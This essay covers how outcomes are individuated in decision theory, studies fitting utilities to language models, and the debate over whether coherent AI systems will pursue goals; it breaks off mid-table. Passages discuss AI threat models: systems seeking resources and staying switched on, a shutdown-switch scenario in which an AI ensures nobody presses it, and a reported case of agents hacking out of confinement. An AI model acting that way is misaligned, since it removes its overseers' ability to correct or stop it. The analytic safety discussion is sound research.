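Herb can defend himself in the same way. He can distinguish "Fiat shares when the alternative was Renault" from "Fiat shares when the alternative was Volkswagen", and put the first at the top of his ranking and the second at the bottom. The same method works on any cycle. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can count "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" as two outcomes.

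This creates a dilemma. If we describe outcomes coarsely, Maurice and the polite guest violate transitivity, though they seem reasonable. If we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, nobody counts as violating it, not even Herb. Broome used this dilemma against a view that goes back to David Hume, on which no preference is irrational in itself and rationality only requires preferences to be consistent with one another. If every set of preferences can pass as consistent, this view doesn't rule out any of them.

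### Three ways to draw the line

Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. An alternative version lets them count as different but requires the agent to be indifferent between them unless they differ in such a way. For Broome, the difference must affect how good the outcome is. Cowardice might affect that, but the fact that Don also had Volkswagen shares for sale presumably doesn't.

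Broome's rule makes some preferences irrational in themselves, so rationality involves more than consistency, which is what Broome set out to show. Applying the rule is a harder problem. Filipović imagines Maurice spending his week at home watching a documentary about mountains, and feeling silly because he has refused to climb one. If that feeling justifies treating the outcomes as different, it is hard to say why Herb's dislike of Fiat doesn't. If the feeling doesn't justify it, Maurice has to ignore something that matters to him. Filipović and Mamou also read the original example differently. Filipović takes the rule to count staying at home as two different outcomes if refusing the mountains really is cowardly, while Mamou takes it to count them as one.

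Pettit (1991), in *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology*, starts from the properties an agent cares about. Mamou illustrates this with John, who wants to see a film tonight although it will disappoint his mother, who hoped to spend time with him. John likes one property of the evening and dislikes another. On this approach, outcomes are the same if they share every property that matters to the agent, and we identify those properties through our everyday understanding of people's motives. Because Maurice cares about courage, staying at home counts as two different outcomes for him.

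But Herb cares about what else Don is selling, so his Fiat shares also count as two outcomes, depending on what else is on offer. Filipović argues that any test based only on the agent's own concerns will be too permissive, because the feelings that make the agent's preferences cyclic also give grounds for telling the outcomes apart, which removes the cycle. Banning properties like "offered next to Volkswagen" doesn't help much, because Herb could instead have a theory about why Italian companies do worse than German ones, and think of it only when he compares the two.

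In 1996 the philosopher James Dreier suggested asking the agent to imagine a choice he could never face. Maurice ranks home without cowardice above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to rank home without cowardice above mountaineering. He can never choose between those two, because being offered mountaineering is what makes staying home cowardly. If he imagines the choice and says he would rather go mountaineering, his preferences are intransitive even under the finer description, so transitivity still rules out some preferences.

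This test doesn't rule out much, though, because Herb can pass it by saying that he likes "Fiat when the alternative was Renault" better than Volkswagen. Mamou adds an example about Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, and she loves Rome even more, but being in Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She would fail the question we asked Maurice, since she would rather ski than stay at home in any case. In her case, we should divide Rome into Rome with homesickness and Rome without it. Dreier's question works once we have divided the right outcome, but we can't use it to find out which outcome to divide.

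Of these three proposals, only Broome's can count Herb as irrational without also counting Maurice as irrational, and it requires a judgement about what is worth caring about. Mamou would leave that judgement to a separate theory. In his view, decision theory assumes that the description already includes everything relevant to the agent, much as Savage advised in the tennis racket example. This is a fair account of how decision theorists work, but it gives no grounds for calling Herb irrational until someone supplies the separate theory.

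Filipović prefers coarse descriptions. His outcomes are things that people can choose and exchange regardless of the alternatives, such as home, Rome and the mountains. Money received as a gift can still differ from stolen money, because its origin doesn't depend on what else is available. On this view, Maurice's preferences are intransitive, and Filipović concludes that rationality doesn't require transitivity in every situation. No utility function over these outcomes can represent Maurice's preferences, so the standard theorems don't apply to him.

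### The Allais choices

Independence raises the same difficulty, as the choices that Allais published in 1953 show. In a common version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

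Many people prefer A to B because A makes them rich for certain. They also prefer D to C because a 10% chance of $5 million seems better than an 11% chance of $1 million. But, as with Ellsberg's bets on the urn, the two pairs differ only in a prize that both options in a pair share, which is the prize on tickets 12 to 100. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D.

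No utilities for the three prizes fit the common choices. Preferring A to B means that

0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u(nothing)

and preferring D to C means the opposite. Savage made the common choices himself at first. After setting out the options as numbered tickets, he decided that preferring D to C had been a mistake.

People who don't want to change their minds can redescribe the outcomes. Someone who chooses B and draws ticket 1 gets nothing and knows that they gave up a certain million. Someone who chooses D and gets nothing never had a certain million to give up. Suppose $5 million has utility 1, $1 million has 0.9, ordinary nothing has 0, and nothing with regret has −0.2. Then:

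- A: 0.9
- B: 0.89 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × (−0.2) = 0.899
- C: 0.11 × 0.9 = 0.099
- D: 0.10 × 1 = 0.100

This person maximises expected utility and makes the common choices. With the other utilities fixed, any utility below −0.1 for "nothing with regret" would have led to the same choices. The preferences don't violate independence, because the "nothing" in B is now a different outcome from the "nothing" in D.

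The defence works only if what people regret is giving up a certainty. Someone who chooses D and draws ticket 1 has also missed a million, which C would have paid. If people regret missing what the other option would have paid on the same ticket, the "nothing" on ticket 1 is equally painful in B and D, and the contradiction returns. We can reasonably ask, as Broome would, whether regret at giving up a certainty is a good reason to value winning nothing differently in B and D. Without some such limit on when outcomes count as different, we could label every outcome with the lottery it came from, and no choice would ever violate independence.

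### Choices that nobody can offer

Finer descriptions also make the theorems more demanding. Maurice's four outcomes form six pairs, and three of them are his original choices. He could face a fourth, between Rome and staying at home after turning down the mountains, if all three holidays were available. The other two pairs are between staying at home without having turned down the mountains and either mountaineering or staying at home after turning them down. Nobody can offer him either choice, because mountaineering would have to be both available and unavailable.

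Completeness also requires a preference in these cases, and between all lotteries over the four outcomes. Savage's constant acts raise a similar problem, but here the impossibility comes from the other options on offer rather than from the state of nature.

How we distinguish outcomes also affects how we measure regret. Suppose the person in the Allais example is indifferent between a 10% chance of $1 million and a 9% chance of $5 million. If nothing has utility 0 and $5 million has utility 1, then $1 million has utility 0.9. But when the million is certain, they require an 11/12 chance (about 92%) of $5 million before they will gamble. If r is the utility of getting nothing and regretting it, then 0.9 = 11/12 + (1/12)r, so r is −0.2.

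That calculation assumes that $5 million is worth the same whether or not the winner risked a certain million to get it. If winning feels better after a brave decision, there are also two outcomes called "$5 million", and the choices no longer determine r. To compare those two outcomes directly, we would have to ask people about situations that can't arise together. Dreier thinks people can answer such questions fairly reliably by using their imagination, but a utility function derived from their answers describes more than what they would choose.

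### Utilities fitted to language models

Researchers face similar decisions when they measure the preferences of language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "You become a fry cook at McDonald's". They gave pairs of these to 23 language models, described them as observations about the state of the world, and asked which implied state the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments, they asked each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders.

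Mazeika and colleagues sampled from the 124,750 possible pairs, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in value. They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average. Suppose two outcomes have average utilities of 1.5 and 0.5, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6. The difference in utility has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the language model should choose the first outcome about 84% of the time. The fitted utilities are the averages that best match the observed choices.

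The more capable models had more consistent preferences. In randomly chosen sets of three outcomes, the largest models' preferences formed a cycle less than 1% of the time. If a coin toss settled each pair, cycles would form 25% of the time. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately.

The researchers also offered lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery and compared it with the average utility of its prizes. The difference was smaller for more capable models. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used choices among lotteries to set the distances between utilities, but the researchers set them by how consistently a model answers. These two methods might give different scales, so an agent could satisfy all four axioms and still fail this test.

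In another test, which did not state the probabilities, Mazeika and colleagues found that the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities for individual candidates, weighted by their chances. This resembles Jeffrey's averaging rule.

### The same car in a different position

Sometimes a model gave the same letter even after the options were swapped. When they had no firm preference, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000.

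Mazeika and colleagues interpret answering "A" in both orders as a way to express indifference when the question doesn't allow it. Averaging over the two orders turns these answers into a 50–50 preference. As support, they show that utilities fit the choices much better after averaging.

Averaging over positions assumes that a car listed first is the same outcome as a car listed second, which is sensible if we want to know about cars. But the better fit after averaging is only weak evidence of indifference to position. A utility function over cars and sums of money has no input for position, so it should fit better once we average out the effect of position, whatever caused that effect.

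A 50–50 score could also reflect either indifference or a gap in the preferences. If GPT-4o were indifferent between the car and $3,000, and preferred more money to less, it should choose $3,100 over the car. If it still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100 and $4,000, it would be unable to rank the car against a range of sums, which violates completeness.

The researchers made similar assumptions about wording. They repeated the questions in seven languages, altered the punctuation and spelling, rephrased the questions, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and inserted the questions into long records of programming work. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the fitted utilities remained strongly correlated across these versions. The overall ranking was therefore stable, though outcomes with similar utilities may still have changed places.

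Later studies have looked for more variation. *Style over Story* (2025) asked models to choose among 200 requirements for a story. It shuffled the list between runs and compared five versions of the task, because earlier work had found that phrasing and position can distort a model's apparent preferences.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several rankings predict a model's choices better than one. The experiments randomised the order of the options and used four wordings for each set of items. For jokes, two of the four wordings told the model that it was a comedian. Combining the answers treats the model's taste as a comedian and its usual taste as the same. If they differ, some of the extra rankings might reflect the roles rather than any conflict within one set of preferences.

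Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether six language models gave consistent amounts of money in answer to two kinds of question. They gave the models a description of a customer's preferences and asked how much the customer would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change for the customer to be indifferent between it and another.

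Suppose a model estimates that the customer would pay up to $400 for one flight and $500 for another, and the prices are $300 and $350. The customer would gain $100 from the first and $150 from the second, so the price of the second could rise by $50 before the customer was indifferent. Ford and colleagues found large and persistent disagreements between the direct answers and calculations like this one, so no single utility function reproduced both. Their test is stricter than checking for cycles, because a transitive ranking can still give inconsistent amounts. It also concerns a model's estimates of someone else's preferences, so it doesn't directly contradict the findings of Mazeika and colleagues.

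### What the sentences stand for

The fitted utility function in *Utility Engineering* assigns values to written sentences, not to complete world-states or histories. A sentence like "You receive a kayak" leaves almost everything about the world open, even though the question mentions states of the world. The model may answer as a program with no use for a kayak, or as a person who lives near a lake. In Jeffrey's terms, the sentence is a proposition, and its utility depends on how likely the model considers each way it could be true.

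Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted a curve to the model's utilities for different numbers of people in each country and compared the curves, without ever asking the model to make that trade. The model may also have associated different circumstances with sentences that differed only in the name of the country. If so, the ratio doesn't compare lives alone.

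In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) examined whether these utilities affect anything besides answers to such questions. They repeated the fitting procedure with seven newer models and outcomes in four areas: religions, animal species, countries and political policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94% of the choices set aside for testing, and at least 89% in every case.

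The researchers then gave each model writing tasks, including essays and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the work won a competition. In one version of each task, the outcome was near the top of that model's ranking, and in the other it was near the bottom. A panel of language models compared the results without seeing the promises. Leaving out ties, the panel preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is not reliably different from chance.

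The models were capable of doing better. When Zhou and Ackerman urged them to try, the panel preferred the result 76.8% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes aren't evidence that those outcomes motivate a model elsewhere. Alternatively, a model that doubts the sponsor exists may treat "the sponsor will fund this" and "this happens" as different outcomes. But doubt is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because promises to fund something harmful did change the work. The panel preferred work done under those promises to work done without a promise only 40.5% of the time.

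## The argument that coherent AI systems will pursue goals

Mazeika and colleagues inferred utilities from the answers of existing language models. An older argument tries to predict how far more capable AI systems will behave. Its best-known author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued that such systems will look to us like expected utility maximisers. His critics replied that anything looks like an expected utility maximiser if we are free enough in choosing what counts as an outcome.

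### From lost pennies to agents that steer the world

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky 2017), Yudkowsky imagines going round the pizza cycle himself and losing a penny. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, which he also wrote, turns this kind of loss into a prediction about AI:

1. An agent that violates the conditions of coherence will sometimes follow a dominated strategy or defeat its own purposes.
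2. Strong and general optimisation removes such behaviour wherever a better alternative is cheap to compute. The optimisation could be training, natural selection or the agent's own changes to itself.
3. A violation that people can predict in advance must be fairly easy to compute, so strong optimisation will already have removed it.
4. People looking at a sufficiently optimised agent therefore can't say in advance where it will be incoherent.

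The conclusion is only about how the agent appears to us. Similarly, a chess grandmaster makes mistakes, but a beginner watching can't tell which moves they will be. Yudkowsky also distinguished being powerful from being highly optimised. A system that got its power by running fixed algorithms on enormous amounts of hardware might still be incoherent in obvious ways. He gave a probability of 75% that any agent powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival would have gone through strong, general optimisation.

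The worry about AI also depends on the claim that a system with a utility function will pursue goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Having resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal. If an AI system's goals differ from ours and it is much better than we are at achieving them, we are in serious danger.

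### A utility function for any behaviour

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, published the best-known reply in 2018. He argued that the further step fails because every possible behaviour maximises some utility function.

Any agent's policy gives an action for every possible history so far. We can define a utility function that assigns 1 to each complete history in which the agent always takes the action its policy gives, and 0 to all others. The agent is then certain to get 1 by following its policy, so its expected utility is 1 whatever the probabilities are, and no other policy can do better.

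Suppose a robot twitches left or right once a second for three seconds, and its policy is left, right, right. The robot behaves optimally under a utility function that assigns 1 to that sequence and 0 to the other seven possible sequences. If its policy were right, right, left, it would be optimal under a different utility function.

Shah's own version added up utility over time, with one unit for each action that matched the policy. A reader who had co-written an earlier paper containing the construction pointed out a flaw. Suppose the policy is for a robot to switch off on the first move, and to twitch left on every later move if it is still on. A robot that follows the policy gets one unit and then nothing. A robot that stays on misses the first unit but gets ten by twitching left for the next ten moves, so the policy isn't optimal. To avoid this, the function must give nothing more after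 the first departure from the policy, or score only complete histories.

Shah also described an agent that always chooses the option labelled "A" and another that acts at random. Neither agent pursues a goal or collects resources. Nobody can exploit them, since it is hard to say what they want to keep. Shah agreed that nobody would give a superhuman understanding of the world to a robot that only twitched. But that is a fact about the people who build AI systems, and no theorem about preferences implies it.

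The reader who pointed out the flaw also objected that physics rules out most such agents. If the robot sees a light that is either on or off each second, after five minutes it could have seen any of 2³⁰⁰ sequences, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No machine could store a separate instruction for each. Shah answered that a random number generator connected to some motors is easy to build. The objection does show that real policies must have short descriptions, but this doesn't rule out twitching at random, which has one.

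Shah thinks of a utility function as a compact description of choices. If an agent satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, six numbers are enough to describe its choices between all 15 pairs of six outcomes and among the infinitely many lotteries over them. In a world without chance, the axioms require little more than a transitive ranking. Shah found it implausible that transitivity alone could show that AI is dangerous.

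The theorem still has content despite his construction, because it is about preferences among all lotteries over the outcomes, including ones the agent never faces. If we could offer an agent any lottery over complete histories, its choices might violate independence. Shah later accepted that the claim has content if we know everything the agent would do in other circumstances. But only one complete history happens, so nobody can watch an agent receive one and then choose again. An observer of actual behaviour can always find a utility function over histories that fits it.

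### The traveller who goes round in a circle

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo 2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo compared treating outcomes as world-states, meaning snapshots of the whole universe, with treating them as complete histories. His example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco.

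Suppose the outcomes are world-states and the traveller starts with $200. Let V be the value of being in a city with a certain amount of money, including the value of whatever the traveller can do next. The traveller could have stayed put at each stage but paid to move, so

V(San Francisco, $200) ≤ V(San Jose, $150) ≤ V(Berkeley, $100) ≤ V(San Francisco, $50)

Being in San Francisco with $50 is therefore at least as good as being there with $200. No utility function over these snapshots can give this ranking if the traveller prefers more money to less. The contradiction depends on that preference, because someone who wanted to get rid of $150 could rank the two the same way. Money plays the same role in Wentworth's argument about measuring sticks, and Ngo notes that money stands for anything the agent values.

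If the outcomes are histories, there is nothing wrong with the trip. Perhaps the traveller enjoys train journeys and values each leg at $60. The three legs are then worth $180 and cost $150, so the trip is $30 better than staying at home. Grace gives the more familiar example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. As in a money pump, they pay to end up where they started, but they also get a holiday they wanted.

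Yudkowsky used a round trip like this as an example of incoherence, so Ngo infers that Yudkowsky didn't have utility over histories in mind. But no coherence theorem requires utility to be defined over world-states. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem works with both world-states and histories, and Ngo knew of no compelling argument that highly optimised agents would care about world-states rather than histories.

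He also thought restricting outcomes to snapshots would rule out some ordinary goals. For example, an author might want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot shows whether she has succeeded, because records of earlier readers may have disappeared or been forged. Shah gave the example of a musician who wants to play a great song from beginning to end, and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. People who care about keeping promises or acting honestly also care about more than the final state.

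One could reply that the laws of physics are reversible, so a complete description of the universe today is enough to work out the past. Ngo doubts that predictions about AI should depend on such a fine detail of physics. If snapshots do contain the whole past, a utility function over snapshots can depend on the past in any way, so it is no more restrictive than one over histories.

His other difficulty is that nobody ever returns to the same world-state. The traveller comes home slightly older and with memories of San Jose. So even if outcomes are snapshots, the last city in the chain isn't quite the same outcome as the first, and the contradiction disappears. In practice we ignore such differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we conclude that they are inconsistent, although only the second offer lets them have an ice cream and remember refusing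 one. But the axioms allow an agent to care enormously about that memory, or about the exact timing of rustling leaves.

A change in the traveller's tastes along the way could also explain the trip, and Ngo knew of no theorem that requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. One reader objected that an agent that foresaw such changes could do better by making a deal with its future selves. This traveller's future selves, for example, could agree to stay in San Francisco and share the $150. Ngo himself expected very capable agents to protect their utility functions from change. He later added that the traveller's beliefs could explain the trip too. It might have thought at each stage that a large prize was waiting in the next city, and an observer who sees only a few choices can't rule this out.

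Ngo concluded that the claim about optimised agents becomes meaningful only if we sort outcomes by the features people consider important and leave out goals that extend over time. The mathematics no longer supports the claim once we add such qualifications. He later wrote that he was no longer confident in his two definitions, though he still believed the general argument.

### Outcomes between snapshots and histories

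A reader of Ngo's essay proposed an option between his two extremes. Two histories would count as the same outcome if no optimisation process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish them. No such process is likely to distinguish a robot twitching left, right, right from one twitching right, left, right, so these would be one outcome. A utility function couldn't then give 1 to the first sequence and 0 to the second, as Shah's construction requires. The traveller's sunburn wouldn't create a new outcome either.

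This is a sensible way to describe outcomes, and it resembles Broome's rule for Maurice's holiday. Broome asks whether a difference makes it rational to prefer one outcome to the other, while the reader asks whether anything is likely to care about the difference. But this way of describing outcomes doesn't exclude the twitching robot, which still maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same value. We could forbid indifference between all outcomes, but that would be another assumption about what AI systems want.

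Ngo replied that coherence arguments add very little if we have to rely on facts about which goals to expect. Someone else suspected that the outcomes an AI system has preferences over would lie between snapshots and histories, and that the theorem would still be worrying for such outcomes. That may be right, but it is a guess about the preferences of future systems.

### Goal pursuit as a premise

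Some of Yudkowsky's defenders say that Shah refuted a claim Yudkowsky never made. They say Yudkowsky assumed an agent that already pursues goals, and argued that it should pursue them by maximising expected utility. Shah accepts that argument. But he thought many readers had come away from Yudkowsky's writing believing that the theorems also show that intelligent systems will have goals, and he objected to that belief.

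Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, points out in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (Byrnes 2021) that the pizza example tacitly assumes the customer cares which pizza they end up with. If the customer doesn't care about pizza but loves making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, then each penny buys them entertainment, and they are satisfying their own preferences very well.

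Byrnes distinguishes preferences about the state of the world after a course of action, especially long after, from all other preferences. This isn't quite the same as Ngo's distinction. The author who wants a thousand years of readers has a preference over histories, but it is still about the future. She might well seek money and influence to protect her book, and a powerful AI system with the same goal might do the same. So an agent that cares about histories isn't necessarily harmless. Most of the danger in goal pursuit depends on caring about later results, whether or not a single snapshot can contain them.

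Byrnes wanted to use other kinds of preference to make AI safer. Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it lets people switch it off or change its goals and doesn't try to provoke them into doing so. He sketches a system that scores each plan on how well it fits two ideas, that there will eventually be lots of paperclips and that humans will remain in control. Suppose one plan scores 0.9 for paperclips and 0.1 for control, and another scores 0.6 and 0.9. A system that averaged the scores would choose the second plan, by 0.75 to 0.5, while one that scored plans only on paperclips would choose the first.

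The second standard isn't a ranking of distant future states, because an AI system could take power from humans now and return it a century later, and the final state might be the same as if humans had stayed in control. Byrnes accepts that his system would make fewer paperclips than one that cared about nothing else. He also leaves open how the system could learn a concept like "humans remain in control" reliably enough.

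A commenter argued that even histories may not be enough. Suppose an AI system ranks histories by whether it turns off when, and only when, someone presses the switch. It can bring about a top-ranked history by making sure nobody ever presses the switch. People want a system that *would* turn off if they pressed the switch, but a history only records what actually happened, which doesn't determine what would have happened if someone had pressed it.

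### Thornley's objection to the first step

The disagreements so far concern what happens if AI systems are coherent, but Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, questioned whether the theorems give them any reason to be coherent. *There are no coherence theorems* collects statements by several writers that a system must either act like an expected utility maximiser or waste resources, including the Arbital summary of Yudkowsky's argument. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which many people have in mind, doesn't mention dominated strategies.

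A reviewer of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* replies that Yudkowsky's essay never mentions von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The reviewer doubts that the theorem should count as a coherence theorem, and says that confusing it with one is the most common mistake in the debate. This is a fair defence of the essay, but it only partly answers Thornley, who had also considered theorems that do include a penalty. De Finetti's and Wald's theorems include one, but neither shows that an agent must have a utility function.

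Another response is to defend the axioms with money pumps, as Gustafsson does in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). These arguments are most convincing against cyclic preferences. Thornley's main target is completeness, the requirement that an agent can compare any two options. Suppose an agent prefers $3,100 to $3,000 but can't rank either sum against a car. No utility function represents these preferences, because the car would need the same utility as both sums, while $3,100 must have more utility than $3,000. An agent with $3,100 might trade it for the car and then trade the car for $3,000, losing $100.

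The agent can avoid this loss without learning to compare cars with money. If it follows the Caprice Rule, it won't make a series of trades when another available series would give it something it prefers to the result. It may keep the $3,100 or take the car, but it won't end up with $3,000. It therefore avoids a dominated strategy even though its preferences remain incomplete.

A comment under *Why not subagents* considers the worry that a short-sighted agent can't always follow this rule. In the example with the dealer, the agent only has to remember that it once had $3,100. But suppose it starts with $3,000 and could trade that for the car, and then trade the car for $3,100. If it doesn't foresee the second trade, it may keep the $3,000 and miss the extra $100. An agent that often faced such offers would have a reason to develop complete preferences, but we can't learn from a representation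 theorem how often an AI system will face them.

Thornley's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that mathematics alone forces AI systems to maximise expected utility. It does not rule out the weaker claim that incoherence tends to put a system at a disadvantage and that there will usually be pressure on the system to remove it.

### Grace's argument from pressure

Grace defends a claim of this kind. She accepts that any behaviour is compatible with maximising expected utility, but thinks coherence is still evidence about which behaviour to expect. A coherence argument can be a reason to think twitching less likely even if it doesn't rule twitching out.

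Her main point is that an observer's ability to find a suitable utility function doesn't make the agent coherent. She asks us to imagine two parked cars, each holding a couple. One couple is enjoying a quiet afternoon. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. We could say that either car wants to stay where it is, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

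Her example of a software agent is a little closer to the pizza cycle. An assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week, $1 more than at the start, and can't go to the morning classes. An observer could suppose the assistant likes agreeing to offers. But if it actually wants its owner to have money and a good membership, and has weighed the two inconsistently, it has a reason to change how it decides.

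Grace writes that such a change might happen because the agent corrects itself, its makers correct it, or more coherent competitors replace it. She argues that the result will usually resemble the original agent. Suppose an agent will buy a red ball for as many as fifteen blue balls and sell one for as few as ten. Each time it buys at fifteen and sells at ten, it loses five blue balls. It will probably settle on a fixed price, such as twelve, rather than come to value some exact sequence of purchases. It will also get what it wants more effectively, because it no longer works against itself. Grace compares the incoherent agent to a company that goes through three chief executives with different plans.

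This is a good answer to the idea that Shah's construction makes coherence irrelevant. An agent with conflicting preferences could remove the conflict by coming to value the exact history it was going to produce anyway, but there is no obvious reason why it would. The argument does assume that the agent starts with fairly ordinary preferences. Grace admits that coherence arguments may not apply to a system that only tends to behave in certain ways and has nothing like preferences. An AI assistant that consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays has no conflict to resolve, though an owner who refuses to pay $13 for a ball might want to fix it if it pays $15 every Tuesday.

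One reader replied that the main thing missing was an account of which parts of a program count as its preferences, rather than a stronger argument from probability. We can observe a system's behaviour and inspect its program, but without such an account we can't tell whether it has the kind of internal conflict that creates the pressure.

The strength of the pressure is also unknown. Grace notes that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and cites the choices people make in Allais's problem. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) states a cautious version of her conclusion: coherence arguments don't imply that advanced AI must be coherent or pursue goals, but they do suggest some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards more goal pursuit in systems that already pursue goals to some extent.

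### Whether training removes strange preferences

In 2026 the argument resumed in the comments under Shah's essay, where a comment that other participants attribute to Yudkowsky said that Shah's objection had missed the point. The comment describes an agent that trades apples, bananas and cherries in a cycle and loses a penny on each trade. In principle, an agent could value that exact history above everything else. But AI companies use reinforcement learning, which scores a system's behaviour and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends on later results, trading in a cycle lowers it, and training will remove the preferences that cause the cycle.

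The comment cites an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a case of AI systems hacking their way out of confinement. According to the comment, agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to do this.

The incident illustrates the theory but doesn't test it. If AI systems did hack their way out, that counts against the idea that real systems will merely twitch. But the comment doesn't compare these agents with others trained differently, or examine their preferences. We also mostly hear about successful attacks, which incoherent agents would rarely produce. The same behaviour could come from agents that care only about results or from agents that, as Byrnes proposed, also care about other things.

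A commenter in the same discussion said that one must first show that an AI system will care about future outcomes before arguing that a very capable system of this kind will seek resources and resist interference. The commenter considered training on results a perfectly good argument for the first step, and expected powerful AI systems to care almost entirely about outcomes, but objected that Yudkowsky's earlier writing had assumed this step without arguing for it. Byrnes had taken a similar position in 2021, writing that there were very good reasons to expect powerful AI to act on preferences about the distant future.

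By this point the two sides hardly disagreed about the theorem. Both accepted that someone can choose histories as outcomes, and that the axioms then permit circular trades. Part of the remaining dispute was about terminology. One participant wanted "coherence arguments" to include claims about training, while another wanted to keep the term for claims about agents that already care about outcomes. The second usage is clearer because it shows where the evidence has to come from. The claim that companies will go on training systems to achieve long-term results, for example, is a prediction about companies and needs evidence about them.

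The claim about training is convincing for preferences that waste effort, but it doesn't apply to every preference over histories. Suppose a programming assistant gets 1 point if its program works and loses 0.01 points for every step. Three edits that cancel out lower its score by 0.03 points, so training will discourage them. Compare an assistant whose preferences depend only on whether the program works with one that prefers to have followed a careful programmer's procedure. If they finish the same programs in the same number of steps, they get the same score, and training on that score can't favour either. The score itself depends on more than the final state, since the finished program doesn't show how many steps it took.

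Competition raises the same question. A participant imagined a classroom stock market in which the students care less about finishing with the most play money than about making prices show their favourite numbers, such as 67 or 666, so they leave obvious profits untaken. Someone replied that these students would soon run out of money and more coherent traders would then set the prices. That seems right for the market, because traders need money to keep trading. It applies to AI systems only to the extent that the systems that gain resources are the ones that survive and spread.

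*Contra "Strong Coherence"* directly disputes the prediction about training. It claims that humans and other animals are not strongly coherent, and that deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, is unlikely to produce systems that are. Mazeika and colleagues' measurements count somewhat against the claim about deep learning, because the largest language models almost never had cyclic preferences between written outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman's experiments give it some support. The models they tested also chose consistently between outcomes, but did not write noticeably better essays when promised a favourite outcome.

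## Results for agents that act over time

The disputes about AI lasted so long partly because people cited theorems that don't specify the outcomes, then disagreed about which outcomes they meant. Some newer results avoid this problem by describing an agent that acts step by step and specifying from the start what the utility function ranges over.

### Markov decision processes

Most of these results use a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It consists of:

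- a set of states, which are world-states rather than Savage's states of nature
- a set of actions
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every combination of current state and action
- a reward, a number for each step that may depend on the current state, the action and the next state

At each step the agent sees the current state and picks an action. The transition rule has the Markov property, which means that the probability of what happens next depends only on the current state and the action. The value of a history is the sum of its rewards, often discounted so that later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total.

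Suppose a small robot moves around a flat with a kitchen, a hall and a study, where every room has a door to both of the others. The states are the three rooms, and at each step the robot can stay where it is or move to another room. If it always ends up in the room it chose, the process is deterministic. The reward specifies what someone wants from the robot.

### Utility on the final state only

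John Wentworth had argued that the usual theorems support utility only over outcomes an agent can bet on. He and David Lorell later proved a small theorem of a different kind in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). It concerns a deterministic process that runs for a fixed time, where only the final state has value. If all final states have the same value, every policy is optimal. The theorem identifies the policies that are optimal only in that trivial case.

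The function v assigns a value v(X) to each final state X. If an optimal policy ends in X from a starting point where it could have reached Y, then v(X) must be at least v(Y). If it also ends in Y from another starting point where it could have reached X, then v(Y) must be at least v(X), so the two are equal. If v(X) = v(Y) and v(Y) = v(Z), then all three are equal. If such equalities connect every final state, the policy can be optimal only for trivial values, which are the same for every final state.

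The converse also holds. We can group final states that must have equal values. If there is more than one group, the policy's choices between groups can't form a cycle, because the groups in a cycle would have to have equal values and so would already be one group. We can therefore rank the groups and assign them values in that order, and the policy is optimal for those values.

Here are three policies for the robot:

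| Policy | What it implies about the final values |
|---|---|
| Always go to the kitchen | The kitchen is at least as good as the hall and the study |
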